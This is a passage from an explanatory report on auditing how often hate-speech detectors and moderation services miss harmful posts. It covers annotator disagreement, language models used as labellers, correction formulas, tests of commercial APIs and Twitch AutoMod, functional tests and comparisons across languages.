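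Culture explains only part of this disagreement. When the researchers drew groups of five annotators at random from all the countries, two groups agreed on only 79% of the memes. Culture therefore seems to account for about 5 percentage points of the average disagreement and 12 points of the disagreement between the United States and India. Seven people with ties to both of those countries explained why the two disagreed on particular memes, and about 85% of their reasons were cultural, such as different social norms or stereotypes that exist in only one country. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) similarly reports that culturally distant countries agreed less than random groups did on posts in English.

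Differences in annotators' standards affect comparisons between languages. American annotators labelled 51% of the memes as hate speech and Chinese annotators 63%, so a detector that classified every version of a meme the same way would probably show more misses in Mandarin. The auditor would have to decide whether the extra misses reflect a failure to apply local standards or just a difference in what annotators count as hate speech.

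### Reading posts in translation

Machine translation can change a post's meaning, so it is a risky substitute for native speakers in an audit. According to a leaked document, Facebook used it for some of its own reviewers, and one Mandarin post meaning "You go die" was translated as "Monkey". In *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*, Lien and Vishwanath (2025) took this post and three other borderline Mandarin posts from the document, with Facebook's translations, and asked 175 English speakers and 88 Mandarin speakers whether each broke the rules.

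Across all four posts, Mandarin speakers were significantly more likely than English speakers to see a violation (z = −4.42). Individually, three of the posts showed a significant difference. Mandarin speakers were more likely to see a violation in two of them, but more English speakers objected to the third, "Die loyal fans", a mistranslation of a phrase about the fans of someone called Chung.

Four posts are too few to show how often translation changes a verdict. The researchers also excluded anyone who objected to two or more harmless control posts, which removed 36% of the English speakers but only 12% of the Mandarin speakers. Since these people were the most inclined to see violations, excluding them may have widened the difference. But the "Monkey" example still shows a danger for audits. If annotators mark that post as harmless because of the translation, it won't count toward the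 FNR, and nobody will notice if the detector missed it.

### Should members of the targeted group decide?

The best argument for giving members of the group a post mentions the final say is that they know things outsiders don't, such as what a code word refers to or when a slur is friendly. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) was an early test of whether group membership changes the labels, using separate pools of African American and LGBTQ annotators. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) tested this for eight groups, collecting labels for each of 6,822 English texts from three members of the group it mentioned and three outsiders. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the texts.

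Outsiders weren't simply less sensitive. They more often saw harm where members saw none, especially in posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people. For posts about Asian people, they more often failed to see harm that members recognised. Using outsiders' labels could therefore inflate the FNR for women, as in language B, while hiding some of the misses for Asian people. Suvarna and colleagues conclude that members' labels should be the gold standard. (The posts were machine-generated, as was the conversation around many of them, so the 27.5% may not hold for real posts.)

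Disabled people's ratings are another reason to ask the people affected by a post whether it is harmful. *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024) reports that toxicity classifiers, including Perspective and OpenAI's, rated ableist comments as less toxic than disabled participants did. The classifiers also gave lower ratings than participants to comments that weren't ableist, so part of the difference may come from how people use a rating scale.

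But members of a group often disagree with each other. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, 21 people labelled posts containing a slur that their own community has reclaimed. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), was 0.21 for the slur against women, 0.15 for the one against gay people and 0.06 for the one against Black people. With agreement this low, choosing different members to label the posts could easily change the FNR.

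This finding doesn't show that outsiders would do better, because no outsiders took part. The sample was also small, the annotators had no training, and reclaimed slurs are among the hardest cases to moderate. But the finding is a good reason not to assume that two or three members can speak for a whole community.

A platform might also object that an audit needs to apply the same standard of harm to every group. Suvarna and colleagues asked whether a post would be toxic to the group it targets, not whether it breaks a rule. If one group's members are more tolerant than another's, their labels will produce different FNRs for the two groups even if the detector treats equivalent posts alike.

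I find this objection persuasive for deciding where the line should be, but not for deciding what a post means.

Group members can decide whether a word is an insult or a joke among friends, and trained annotators can then apply the written rule using that interpretation. If members disagree about the meaning, the auditor should record the disagreement.

### Majority votes and split votes

Most datasets combine several annotators' judgements into one label by majority vote, which discards any disagreement between them. Such disagreement is common. According to *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts in HateXplain, a hate speech dataset. In 405 of the 950 disputed test posts, they disagreed only over whether the post was hate speech or merely offensive. An audit that counts both as harmful can ignore those 405 disputes, but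 in an audit of hate speech alone, the majority vote determines whether each of those posts is included.

The effect on the FNR can be large. In this invented example, three annotators judge each post:

| Annotators who see harm | Posts | Missed by the detector |
|---|---|---|
| **3 of 3** | 100 | 5 |
| **2 of 3** | 60 | 24 |
| **1 of 3** | 60 | 42 |

The FNR is 5% if a post counts as harmful only when every annotator judges it so, 18% by majority vote and 32% if one vote is enough. An auditor can also weight each post by the share of annotators who saw harm, which gives 35 weighted misses out of 160, or 22%. Weighting keeps the minority's judgement in the result, but also annotators' careless mistakes.

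### Language models as labellers

Human labelling is slow and expensive, so platforms have started to use LLMs instead. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that this made labelling at Pinterest about 15 times faster and over 10 times cheaper, at comparable quality. Tian and colleagues found that LLMs labelled adult content about as well as a single non-expert, but not as well as specialists.

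LLMs can make the same kind of mistake as the annotators in language B. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs*, GPT-5 mini's labels differed from the original human labels on 13.6% of 7,838 samples. It marked 748 samples as hate that humans had labelled harmless, and 270 as harmless that humans had labelled hate. Some of these disagreements may be due to human error. The problem is probably worse in languages with less training data. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) tested 17 models on Bangla hate speech and found widespread bias, confused labels and strong sensitivity to small prompt changes.

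LLM labels can also hide misses if the labeller and the detector fail on the same posts. Suppose a detector misses 40 of 100 coded attacks, and the labeller also overlooks 40. If their errors are independent, the labeller will overlook about 16 of the detector's misses and 24 of its catches. That leaves 24 misses among 60 labelled attacks, so the measured FNR is still 40%. But if the labeller overlooks 35 of the misses and only 5 of the catches, the audit will find 5 misses among 60 labelled attacks, an FNR of 8%.

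There is good evidence that language models share errors, though most of it comes from tasks other than identifying harmful posts. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. When one model judged others, it overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company.

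A panel of several models helps less than one might expect. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of r, the panel is worth roughly this many independent judges:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. They also found that in up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reported a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent judges, and all nine were wrong on the same 5.1% of items.

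Using a different type of system as the labeller may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that LLMs and models built specifically for grading make correlated errors. In moderation, Chance and Chang found that both general-purpose and moderation-specific models did worst on posts containing the n-word. The models could share a weakness, but the labels could also be the cause, since the human annotators agreed least on this slur.

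An auditor can also get a misleading result just by trying several models and prompts. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) tested 18 models on 37 labelling tasks and found that, for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no effect existed, at least one combination of model and prompt could produce a false positive. Auditors should therefore choose the model and prompt before they see any gap.

### Finding and correcting label errors

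The usual safeguard is to have two people label each post independently and a third resolve their disagreements. The Bluesky study did this, and its two annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.813. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement matters when harm is rare. If two annotators each mark 5% of posts as harmful and agree on 94% of all posts, kappa is only 0.37, because chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement.

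In language B, double labelling would work well if the annotators made mistakes independently. Both would wrongly mark only about 2 of the 900 harmless posts as harmful, and a reliable third person would correct the mistakes on which they disagreed, lowering the apparent FNR from 38% to 12%. But if both annotators misread the same slang, they would agree on the wrong label and the apparent FNR would stay at 38%. Tian and colleagues treat high agreement combined with low accuracy as a sign that labellers share a misunderstanding of the policy. To detect this, a specialist needs to check some of the posts on which the annotators agree.

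Auditors should report annotator agreement for each group, because an overall figure can hide a group with unreliable labels. In the data from Suvarna and colleagues, alpha ranged from 0.30 for posts about LGBTQ+ people to 0.47 for posts about women. It also helps to recompute the false negative rates with other defensible labels, such as those from group members or a stricter vote. If the gap between groups disappears with any of these labels, the auditor should report that the conclusion depends on the choice of labels.

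Annotators may overlook some harmful posts, which makes the true FNR uncertain. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) derives limits on the true FNR for a similar problem in studying reoffending, where arrest records leave out crimes that never led to an arrest. If the labels show 10 misses and 90 catches, and annotators overlooked another 20 harmful posts, the detector may have caught all 20 or none of them. The true FNR is therefore between 10/120 and 30/120, or 8% and 25%. That range is too wide to establish a gap of a few percentage points between two groups.

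With a carefully labelled subsample, an auditor can go further and correct the estimate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the standard method, the Rogan–Gladen estimator. It can be written as:

true share harmful = (share labelled harmful − f) / (s − f)

Here, s is the labeller's recall and f is its false-positive rate, both measured on the subsample. To correct an FNR, the auditor can apply the formula separately to the posts that the detector flagged and those it didn't. In language B, s is 100% and f is 5%. The annotators marked 6.05% of the 901 unflagged posts as harmful, and the formula reduces this to 1.1%, or 10 posts. The same calculation gives 90 harmful posts among the 99 flagged ones, so the corrected FNR is 10%.

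When harm is rare, a small error in f can change the corrected FNR a lot. If the auditor measured f as 4% instead of 5%, the corrected FNR would be 18%, and at 6% it would be below 1%. An error of one percentage point is quite likely even with 500 carefully labelled harmless posts. Labelling more posts by machine won't fix this, because the uncertainty from the human sample remains, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a confidence interval that accounts for this uncertainty, and a way to divide the human labelling that shortens the interval.

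*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimator also becomes unstable when the labeller is bad at telling the two classes apart, because s − f is then small. It describes an alternative, PPI++, which starts from the average of the human labels and adjusts it using the difference between the machine's labels on the full sample and on the human-labelled part.

The subsample has to resemble the posts it is used to correct. Dobi and colleagues draw theirs with the same sampling method as the main sample, because a labeller may make more mistakes on high-risk posts. An auditor looking for uneven misses should measure s and f separately for each group or language, and for flagged and unflagged posts. If the auditor measured f only in language A, the result would be 0%, and using it to correct language B would leave the false gap unchanged.

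## Testing detectors with prepared examples

An auditor who has chosen groups and reference labels can test a detector without help from the company that runs it. The auditor sends the detector examples whose correct answers are known, records which it flags, and calculates the FNR for each target group or category. This is often practical because companies offer detectors through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another.

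The examples can come from a labelled dataset of posts. Researchers also write functional tests (sets of short sentences that each check one ability) and counterfactual pairs (sentences that differ only in the group they name).

### Five commercial services on four datasets

In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues sent over five million queries to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and to Perspective. They compared results for eight target groups: women, and Asian, Black, disabled, Jewish, Latinx, LGBTQIA+ and Muslim people. They ran the main experiments in March and April, repeated them in June and July, and got consistent results.

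The examples came from four public datasets. Civil Comments (long comments) and HateXplain (short posts) contain mostly explicit hate speech. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) and ToxiGen contain mostly implicit hate speech, which uses stereotypes, irony or code instead of slurs or open abuse. According to one ToxiGen sentence, for example, people's worth depends on how much melanin is in their skin. SBIC consists of real posts, while a language model generated the ToxiGen sentences.

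The first number in each cell is the FNR and the second is the FPR.

| | Civil Comments (explicit) | HateXplain (explicit) | SBIC (implicit) | ToxiGen (implicit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Amazon** | 8.1% / 7.5% | 20% / 44.2% | 25.1% / 12.9% | 51.9% / 7.2% |
| **Google** | 1.8% / 58.4% | 4% / 76.8% | 22.4% / 50.3% | 35.5% / 39.1% |
| **Microsoft** | 28.1% / 20.4% | 10.3% / 61.2% | 42% / 32% | 63.9% / 16.4% |
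| **OpenAI** | 25.6% / 17.1% | 8.9% / 41.1% | 53.4% / 9% | about 54% / 5.6% |
| **Perspective** | 20.9% / 3.3% | 20.6% / 42.3% | 55% / 21.8% | 75.4% / 1.2% |

The paper gives OpenAI's FNR on ToxiGen as 33.2%, but this doesn't fit the accuracy of 70.3% printed beside it. Half of the ToxiGen examples are hateful, so accuracy should equal 1 − (FNR + FPR)/2. With an FPR of 5.6%, that implies an FNR of about 54%, which is the number in the table. The other four services' ToxiGen results fit the formula. The correction moves OpenAI from the lowest FNR of the five services on ToxiGen to the third lowest.

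Every service missed a larger share of the hateful posts in both implicit datasets than in either explicit one. Perspective missed about 21% of the hateful posts in the explicit datasets and 75% of those in ToxiGen. Google's service missed only 1.8% of the hateful posts in Civil Comments, but it also flagged 58.4% of the harmless ones, so it would be a poor choice for automatic removal.

Perspective's results also suggest that a detector can score higher on familiar test data. Its AUC was 97% on Civil Comments, a dataset published by its developer, Jigsaw, which had reported similar results. On the other three datasets, it was between 70% and 83%. Harder material may explain some of the difference, but developers can train on any public dataset, and a detector will probably miss fewer of the examples it was trained on than of new posts. Auditors can reduce this risk by collecting fresh posts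 and keeping them private. Fresh posts also help when people change how they produce abuse. *HateBench* (2025), for instance, found that detectors had more trouble with hate speech written by newer language models.

The FNRs also depend on the thresholds used in the audit, and platforms that use these services can choose their own. When comparing services, it helps to report FNRs at several thresholds, including thresholds set so that every service has the same FPR.

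Balanced test sets can also overstate how many of a detector's flags would be correct on a real platform. Suppose a detector catches 90% of harmful posts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If half of the test posts are harmful, about 95% of its flags are correct. If only 1% of the posts on a platform are harmful, about 15% are correct. The FNR is 10% in both cases, but a platform that can't tolerate so many wrongful flags may raise the threshold, and the detector will then miss more harmful posts. Some evidence suggests this trade-off is hard to avoid. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tested open-source models, Perspective and GPT-5.1 on tweets, and found no threshold that gave both high precision and high recall in any of the languages studied.

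### Which groups' attackers got through

Hartmann and colleagues broke their results down by group mainly with pinned AUC, a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold. They concluded that the services were most accurate on posts about women, followed by posts about Black people, and significantly less accurate on posts about LGBTQIA+, disabled and Jewish people. These are some of the results for ToxiGen, where 50% is about what random scores would achieve:

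| | Women | Black people | LGBTQIA+ people | Disabled people | Jewish people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Amazon** | 86% | 68% | 69% | 80% | 77% |
| **Google** | 76% | 66% | 57% | 41% | 49% |
| **Microsoft** | 71% | 66% | 49% | 68% | 64% |
| **OpenAI** | 82% | 87% | 86% | 93% | 86% |
| **Perspective** | 90% | 75% | 73% | 82% | 81% |

OpenAI's service performs best for disabled people and worst for women, the reverse of the general pattern. But the sample contained only 202 sentences about women, half of them hateful, so small differences may be due to chance.

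A low AUC doesn't show whether a service misses attacks on a group or wrongly flags harmless posts about it. The paper has no table of false negative rates by group, and its descriptions of those rates are slightly inconsistent. The results section reports that most services often missed hate speech against disabled people, and that attacks on Asian and Latinx people were also more likely to go undetected, especially by Microsoft's service. The abstract instead singles out implicit hate speech against LGBTQIA+ people. The evidence that these services miss implicit hate speech is therefore much stronger than the evidence about which group is most affected.

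The researchers read a sample of 1,086 of the services' misses from ToxiGen and HateXplain. Depending on the service, they classed 19% to 28% as implicit hate and another 15% to 22% as hateful posts that the service had apparently treated as neutral description. They also used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word raises or lowers a score, and found that words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" contributed to hateful sentences being scored as harmless.

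The readers decided that 7% to 12% of the misses weren't hateful, and they were unsure about another 12% to 18%. Some of the measured false negative rate probably comes from wrong labels, which is a good reason for auditors to read a sample of the misses before publishing a rate.

These results describe the services as they were in mid-2024. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will remain active only until December 31, 2026, and users will get no direct help in moving to a replacement. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) discuss what researchers who used it as a measuring tool can learn from the closure. OpenAI's service has also changed. The audit documented text-moderation-001, but a 2025 study used a newer model that can also process images. Amazon and Microsoft didn't disclose the dates of their models,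 so outsiders can't easily tell when an audit needs repeating.

### A closed channel on Twitch

An audit of a commercial API doesn't necessarily show how well a particular platform protects its users. In the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, researcher Neil Fasching notes that Facebook, Instagram and X don't make clear which models they use.

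*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) instead tested a platform's own detector, AutoMod. Streamers on the live-streaming site Twitch can use this tool to hold back chat messages containing various kinds of unwanted content. The researchers set up channels that only they could see, so their tests exposed nobody else to the messages. One automated account posted messages, a second recorded which ones a viewer would see, and a third received AutoMod's record of each message it held back and the reason. They used over 107,000 comments from four datasets and sent about 300,000 messages in all.

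Twitch repeatedly banned the researchers' accounts, so they had to create at least 30. Some messages, mostly ones containing slurs, disappeared without reaching either the viewer or AutoMod's queue, apparently because an earlier filter had removed them. If the researchers had scored only what AutoMod recorded, they would have miscounted those messages.

With all four of its discrimination filters at their strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful messages, an FNR of 78%. It did best on DynaHate, a set of examples that people wrote to fool hate speech detectors, but still missed 59% of them. It missed 81% of the hateful posts from SBIC, 93% of those from ToxiGen and 94% of those from the Implicit Hate Corpus.

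The labels may have been stricter than Twitch's rules. Every annotator had found the SBIC posts offensive, for example, which isn't the same as breaking a rule on hate speech. But AutoMod also did poorly compared with seven language models that the researchers gave Twitch's guidelines and asked to judge a sample of the comments, so strict labels probably don't explain all the misses. A badly chosen setting doesn't explain them either. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, moving from the weakest active setting to the strictest raised recall only from 5.3% to 6.4%.

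AutoMod appears to rely heavily on slurs to detect offensive posts. The researchers took 110 offensive SBIC posts that it had missed, none of which contained a slur, and replaced the group names with slurs for the same groups. AutoMod then caught all 110. Because nothing else in the posts changed, this is much stronger evidence than the difference in AutoMod's results between the explicit and implicit datasets, which also differ in their sources, length and labels.

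This dependence affects groups differently. AutoMod caught more of the attacks on men, Black people and people with mental disabilities than attacks on other groups. The earlier filter accounted for 37.4% of the recall on SBIC and DynaHate for Black people, compared with 6.1% for Jewish people and 8.6% for Muslims. It often removed messages containing the n-word, but a word filter presumably does little against attacks on Black people that avoid the word. The result for people with mental disabilities also depended on the examples, since AutoMod missed 98% of the attacks on them in some of the data.

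Adding more words to the filter would probably reduce misses but also block many permitted messages. When the researchers generated educational or empowering statements containing sensitive words, AutoMod blocked 98.5% of them at its strictest setting, although Twitch's guidelines allow such uses. Users could also evade the filter with changes such as extra spaces or altered spelling, which lowered its recall on a set of sensitive phrases from 100% to as little as 4%, though it still recognised most altered versions of the n-word.

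### Functional tests

In the audit of commercial services, altered spellings accounted for at most 3% of the misses the researchers read. The datasets may have contained few altered spellings, so this doesn't show that the services could handle them. A functional test avoids the problem by including a known number of examples of each type.

HateCheck has 29 such tests, containing 3,728 short English sentences. Its developers chose the tests after reviewing earlier research and interviewing people from civil society groups. Some tests contain hateful sentences, such as threats, implicit insults or slurs with altered spellings. Others contain harmless sentences that look similar, such as a reply that quotes hate speech to condemn it. A multilingual version applies the same approach to other languages.

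An auditor calculates an error rate for each test separately. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) did this for three language models, averaging over several definitions of hate speech:

| | Mistral | Flan-T5 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Implicit insults missed** | 42% | 29% | under 6% |
| **Hate with added spaces missed** | 33% | 25% | 8% |
| **Hate with digits for letters missed** | 27% | 22% | 6% |
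| **Quotations in counter-speech wrongly flagged** | 77% | 85% | 94% |

Llama-3 missed the least, but it also flagged nearly every case of someone quoting hate speech to object to it. It may have been flagging hateful words regardless of how people used them. Mistral missed 39% of the hateful sentences in the slur test, the kind of content that AutoMod was best at catching.

Newer models do much better. The four models that Wang and Song tested in September 2026 all had balanced accuracy above 95% on HateCheck, although MiniMax M3.1 Flash still wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 sentences that quoted hate speech to challenge it. HateCheck has been public since the end of 2020, so part of the improvement could come from models having been trained on it.

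Functional tests are better at finding weaknesses than at ruling them out. A detector that misses 42% of a few dozen plain implicit insults probably has a real problem, but one that catches them all could still fail on a meme or a new code word. The average over all 29 tests isn't an estimate of the FNR on a platform, because the test developers chose how many sentences of each type to include rather than matching the mix that users post.

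Errors can also reveal a disagreement about definitions. All four models that Wang and Song tested gave the wrong answer on the same 26 sentences, whereas independent errors would have produced about 2.7 such cases. Of the 26, 24 were insults like "You are human garbage." HateCheck labels these sentences harmless because they don't attack a protected group, but the models treated them as hate speech. An auditor whose definition of harm includes personal abuse would need to relabel them before scoring.

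### Changing only the group's name

Counterfactual pairs rule out the possibility that attacks on one group are simply harder to detect, because only the group's name changes.

Hartmann and colleagues made about 35,000 pairs of texts by replacing 34 terms for marginalised groups with terms for a corresponding majority. In one pair, the services gave "Being Muslim is fun" an average score of 0.42 and "Being Christian is fun" an average of 0.36. Neither sentence is hateful, so a higher score for one group mainly indicates a risk of wrongly flagging text about that group. LGBTQIA+ terms raised scores in every sample and with every service.

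A detector's scores may differ between groups on harmless sentences but not on hateful ones. Amazon's service gave harmless sentences higher scores when they mentioned Muslims or Jewish people, but this effect vanished on hateful sentences. This is probably because the other words in a hateful sentence already push the score close to its maximum, so the group's name can't raise it much.

Lower scores on harmless sentences are weak evidence that a detector misses attacks on a group. "Being Latinx is fun" scored 0.24, against 0.33 for the version about white people, and the researchers took the generally favourable scores for Latinx and Asian people as support for their finding that the services under-detect attacks on these groups. But a sentence with either score is unlikely to be flagged. To find out whether the lower scores lead to misses, an auditor has to test hateful sentences whose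 scores could fall below the threshold for flagging.

Hateful pairs are harder to write because the two versions need to be equally hateful. A stereotype about one group may make no sense about another, and slurs rarely have exact equivalents. Researchers therefore tend to use blunt sentences such as "I have so much disdain for these [group]." These sentences allow a fair comparison but leave out most of the implicit hate speech that is difficult to detect.

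Wang and Song tested four models on hateful HateCheck templates, changing only the name of the group. The change altered Hy4 Preview's verdict on 10.5% of the templates, DeepSeek Flash's on 6.2%, and the other two models' on 2.2% and 0.9%. To understand why the models missed hateful sentences about women more often, Wang and Song examined the models' explanations. In 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 Preview missed the version about women, it described the sentence as personal dislike or denied that it attacked a group, but called the same sentence about another group an attack on a protected group.

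Adding HateCheck's definition to the prompt did little to reduce the models' excess FNR for women, although the definition lists sex as a protected characteristic. The excess fell from 8.3 to 6.7 percentage points for Hy4 Preview and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek Flash, and neither change was statistically significant. The definition also made Hy4 Preview miss more attacks on immigrants. As Wang and Song acknowledge, a model's stated reasons don't necessarily reflect how it reached its decision, but auditors can use them to decide what to test next.

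### Seven systems and 125 groups

The same idea can cover many more groups if a computer assembles the sentences. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) combined "all" or "some" with one of 125 group names, a hateful phrase and, in most cases, a call to exclude or harm the group. This produced 7,668 hateful sentences for every group, and harmless sentences added for comparison brought the full set to over 1.3 million. Fasching and Lelkes sent the sentences to OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation services, Perspective, and four general-purpose language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3).

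Average scores across the seven systems, on a scale from 0 to 1, were highest for attacks based on sexual orientation (0.82), race (0.79) and gender (0.77). They were lower for religion (0.74), disability (0.72), migration (0.69) and age (0.60), and lower still for class (0.58) and education (0.56). The systems also disagreed considerably about particular groups:

| Target of the sentences | Highest average score | Lowest average score |
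|---|---|---|
| **Asian people** | 0.999 (Mistral's service) | 0.627 (Perspective) |
| **Christians** | 0.970 (Mistral's service) | 0.588 (GPT-4o and Perspective) |
| **"Woke people"** | 0.943 (Mistral's service) | 0.417 (OpenAI's service) |
| **Black people, named with the most severe slur** | 1.0 (Mistral's service and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.810 (Perspective) |

For 98 of the 125 groups, the standard deviation of the scores across the seven systems was above 0.2, so the choice of system could make a large difference to how well a platform protects some groups. The systems disagreed much less on the worst slurs, which fits the Twitch results.

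These averages can't be converted to FNRs without the individual scores. Suppose one detector gives 100 hateful sentences a score of 0.6 each, while another gives 60 of them a score of 1 and 40 a score of 0. Both average 0.6. Fasching and Lelkes inferred that OpenAI's service flags scores above about 0.40 and Mistral's flags scores above about 0.629. The first detector would miss none of the sentences at the lower threshold and all of them at the higher one, while the second would miss 40% at either.

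Differences between categories can also be misleading. The group names include slurs as well as neutral terms, so a category with more slurs may get a higher average score for that reason alone. Other targets, such as "anti-vaxxers", aren't protected groups under many platforms' rules, so those platforms may want attacks on them to score low.

Models may also refuse to score a sentence, as Mistral Large often did when sentences contained slurs. If an auditor drops those sentences, the rest may not be representative. If the auditor counts each refusal as a miss, the FNR may be too high, since a platform could send refused posts to a human reviewer. It is best to report refusals separately for each group.

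Fasching and Lelkes also tested sentences of the form "All [slur] are great people." When the slur targeted Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the sentences between 0.855 and 0.998, while OpenAI's service scored them between 0.018 and 0.142. The low scores are misses only if the rule bans slurs regardless of context. The four general-purpose models all date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how their successors would perform, but an auditor could easily send the same sentences to a newer model.

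### Other kinds of harmful content

All of these audits focused on hate speech or toxic comments. OpenAI's moderation service also scores posts for self-harm, sexual content and violence, and Fasching and Lelkes point out that these categories need separate evaluation. A low false negative rate for hate speech is no evidence that a detector will catch fraud or encouragement to self-harm.

One good reason to expect the rate to vary is that training usually rewards a detector for reducing its total number of errors, which favours common categories. Suppose the training data contain 9,700 hateful posts and 300 that encourage self-harm. A change that catches another 2% of the hateful posts removes 194 errors, while one that catches half of the self-harm posts removes only 150. Unless the developers give the rarer category extra weight, training will favour the first change. Hartmann and colleagues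 suggest that the misses for disabled, Asian and Latinx people have a similar cause, since attacks on these groups are rare in training data. They couldn't check this because the companies' data were private.

A shortage of examples is a bigger problem when harmful content is worded indirectly. Explicit hate speech reuses the same slurs, so a detector that has learned one from a few examples can recognise it elsewhere. "Everyone would be happier without you" and "You know what you need to do" can both encourage suicide, but they share no telltale word, and each could appear in a harmless conversation. Fraud can be even harder to recognise from the text, because a fake investment offer may read like a genuine one. The evidence may be in the account's history or on the linked website.

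Results by category can therefore depend heavily on how the auditor's examples are worded. AutoMod's four filters for different kinds of hate give an indication of how much. These are the FNRs that Shukla and colleagues found when they tested each filter on the kind of hate it was meant to catch:

| Filter | DynaHate | SBIC | ToxiGen | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Disability** | 55.8% | 77.6% | 97.1% | 89.4% |
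| **Misogyny** | 74.2% | 72.7% | 96.1% | 81.0% |
| **Race, ethnicity and religion** | 79.5% | 82.7% | 93.4% | 87.7% |
| **Sex, sexuality and gender** | 74.7% | 68.0% | 94.3% | 82.5% |

The disability filter missed the smallest share of posts in DynaHate but the largest share in ToxiGen. It also missed the largest share overall, probably because a large part of its examples came from ToxiGen. An auditor who used only DynaHate would have concluded that Twitch protects disabled people best.

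The same thing could happen when comparing hate speech with fraud if the hate speech examples were mostly slurs and the fraud examples were mostly subtle. To prevent this, an auditor can collect fixed numbers of open and indirect examples for every category and report the FNR for each type separately. Each category also needs harmless examples that resemble the harmful ones, such as a post offering support to someone who is suicidal or a bank's warning about a scam.

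## Comparing detection across languages

An auditor can compare a detector's treatment of two groups by changing the group's name in a sentence and leaving the rest alone. That doesn't work for languages, because changing the language changes the whole sentence. If a detector misses 15% of the harmful posts in a Portuguese test set and 30% in a Hindi one, the detector may be worse at Hindi, the Hindi posts may be harder to classify, or the Hindi annotators may count more posts as harmful.

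*Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026), a review of 37 benchmarks, describes a case where the test data probably affected how languages ranked. In a research competition called HASOC, teams built hate speech detectors for Assamese, Bengali, Bodo and English. Bodo has the fewest digital resources of the four, yet the best Bodo system reached an F1 of 0.85, against 0.81 for the best English one. The Bodo posts were the easiest on average, and annotators agreed about them far more often than about the English posts (kappa of 0.63 against 0.37). The scores are therefore poor evidence that Bodo speakers get better protection.

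### Dialects, mixed languages and scripts

A result reported for "Arabic" may apply to only one dialect. AraSafe, one of the benchmarks in the review, collected 12,000 prompts from 110 native speakers in eight countries, but about two-thirds of the contributors came from Egypt. A low FNR on those prompts would be weak evidence that a detector works on Moroccan or Algerian posts, whose vocabulary and grammar can differ a lot from Egyptian Arabic.

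Many people also mix languages within a post. Singlish combines English with Malay, Hokkien and Tamil, and millions of South Asians switch between Hindi and English. If an auditor's software gives each post a single language label, a mixed post may end up in the wrong test set or in none. Few benchmarks would reveal the problem. Mustafa and Wu scored 27 safety benchmarks from 0 to 2 on their coverage of dialects and mixed language, and 18 got 0. The two reviewers agreed only weakly on this item in a reliability check, so the exact count is uncertain. *HateCheckHIn* (2022), an early attempt to fill the gap, added six multilingual tests to 28 ordinary ones for Hindi. Every model it tested did very badly on those six.

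Script can matter as much as vocabulary. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* tested a keyword list on Hindi sentences written in Latin letters, as much informal Hindi is online. The list's Hindi entries were in Devanagari, the standard script, so it matched nothing, missing all of the implicit hate and wrongly flagging none of the harmless sentences. An auditor who reported only wrongful flags would have concluded that the list treated Hindi speakers better than speakers of the other ten languages tested.

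### Three ways to build a test

The cheapest way to cover many languages is to translate one set of examples into all of them. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes a guard model, which screens requests to a chatbot and the chatbot's answers. Its developers ran their English test sets through a translation model, leaving only labels such as "User:" in English. Every language then has the same topics and the same mix of open and coded abuse, so neither can explain a difference in FNR between languages.

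Translation itself can still distort the comparison. Mustafa and Wu report that the team behind the LinguaSafe benchmark cut the error rate in its Bengali translations from 71% to 12% by having language models and people refine them. Another team found that ChatGPT refused to translate some unsafe content and altered some unsafe answers. If a translation turns a threat into a mild complaint, a detector that correctly ignores it will appear to have missed a threat. Translated tests also leave out abuse that has no English original, such as a local insult or a code word for an ethnic group. So a translated test can show that a detector handles the same content worse in one language if native speakers have checked the text, but it can't show how much of the abuse people actually write in that language the detector misses.

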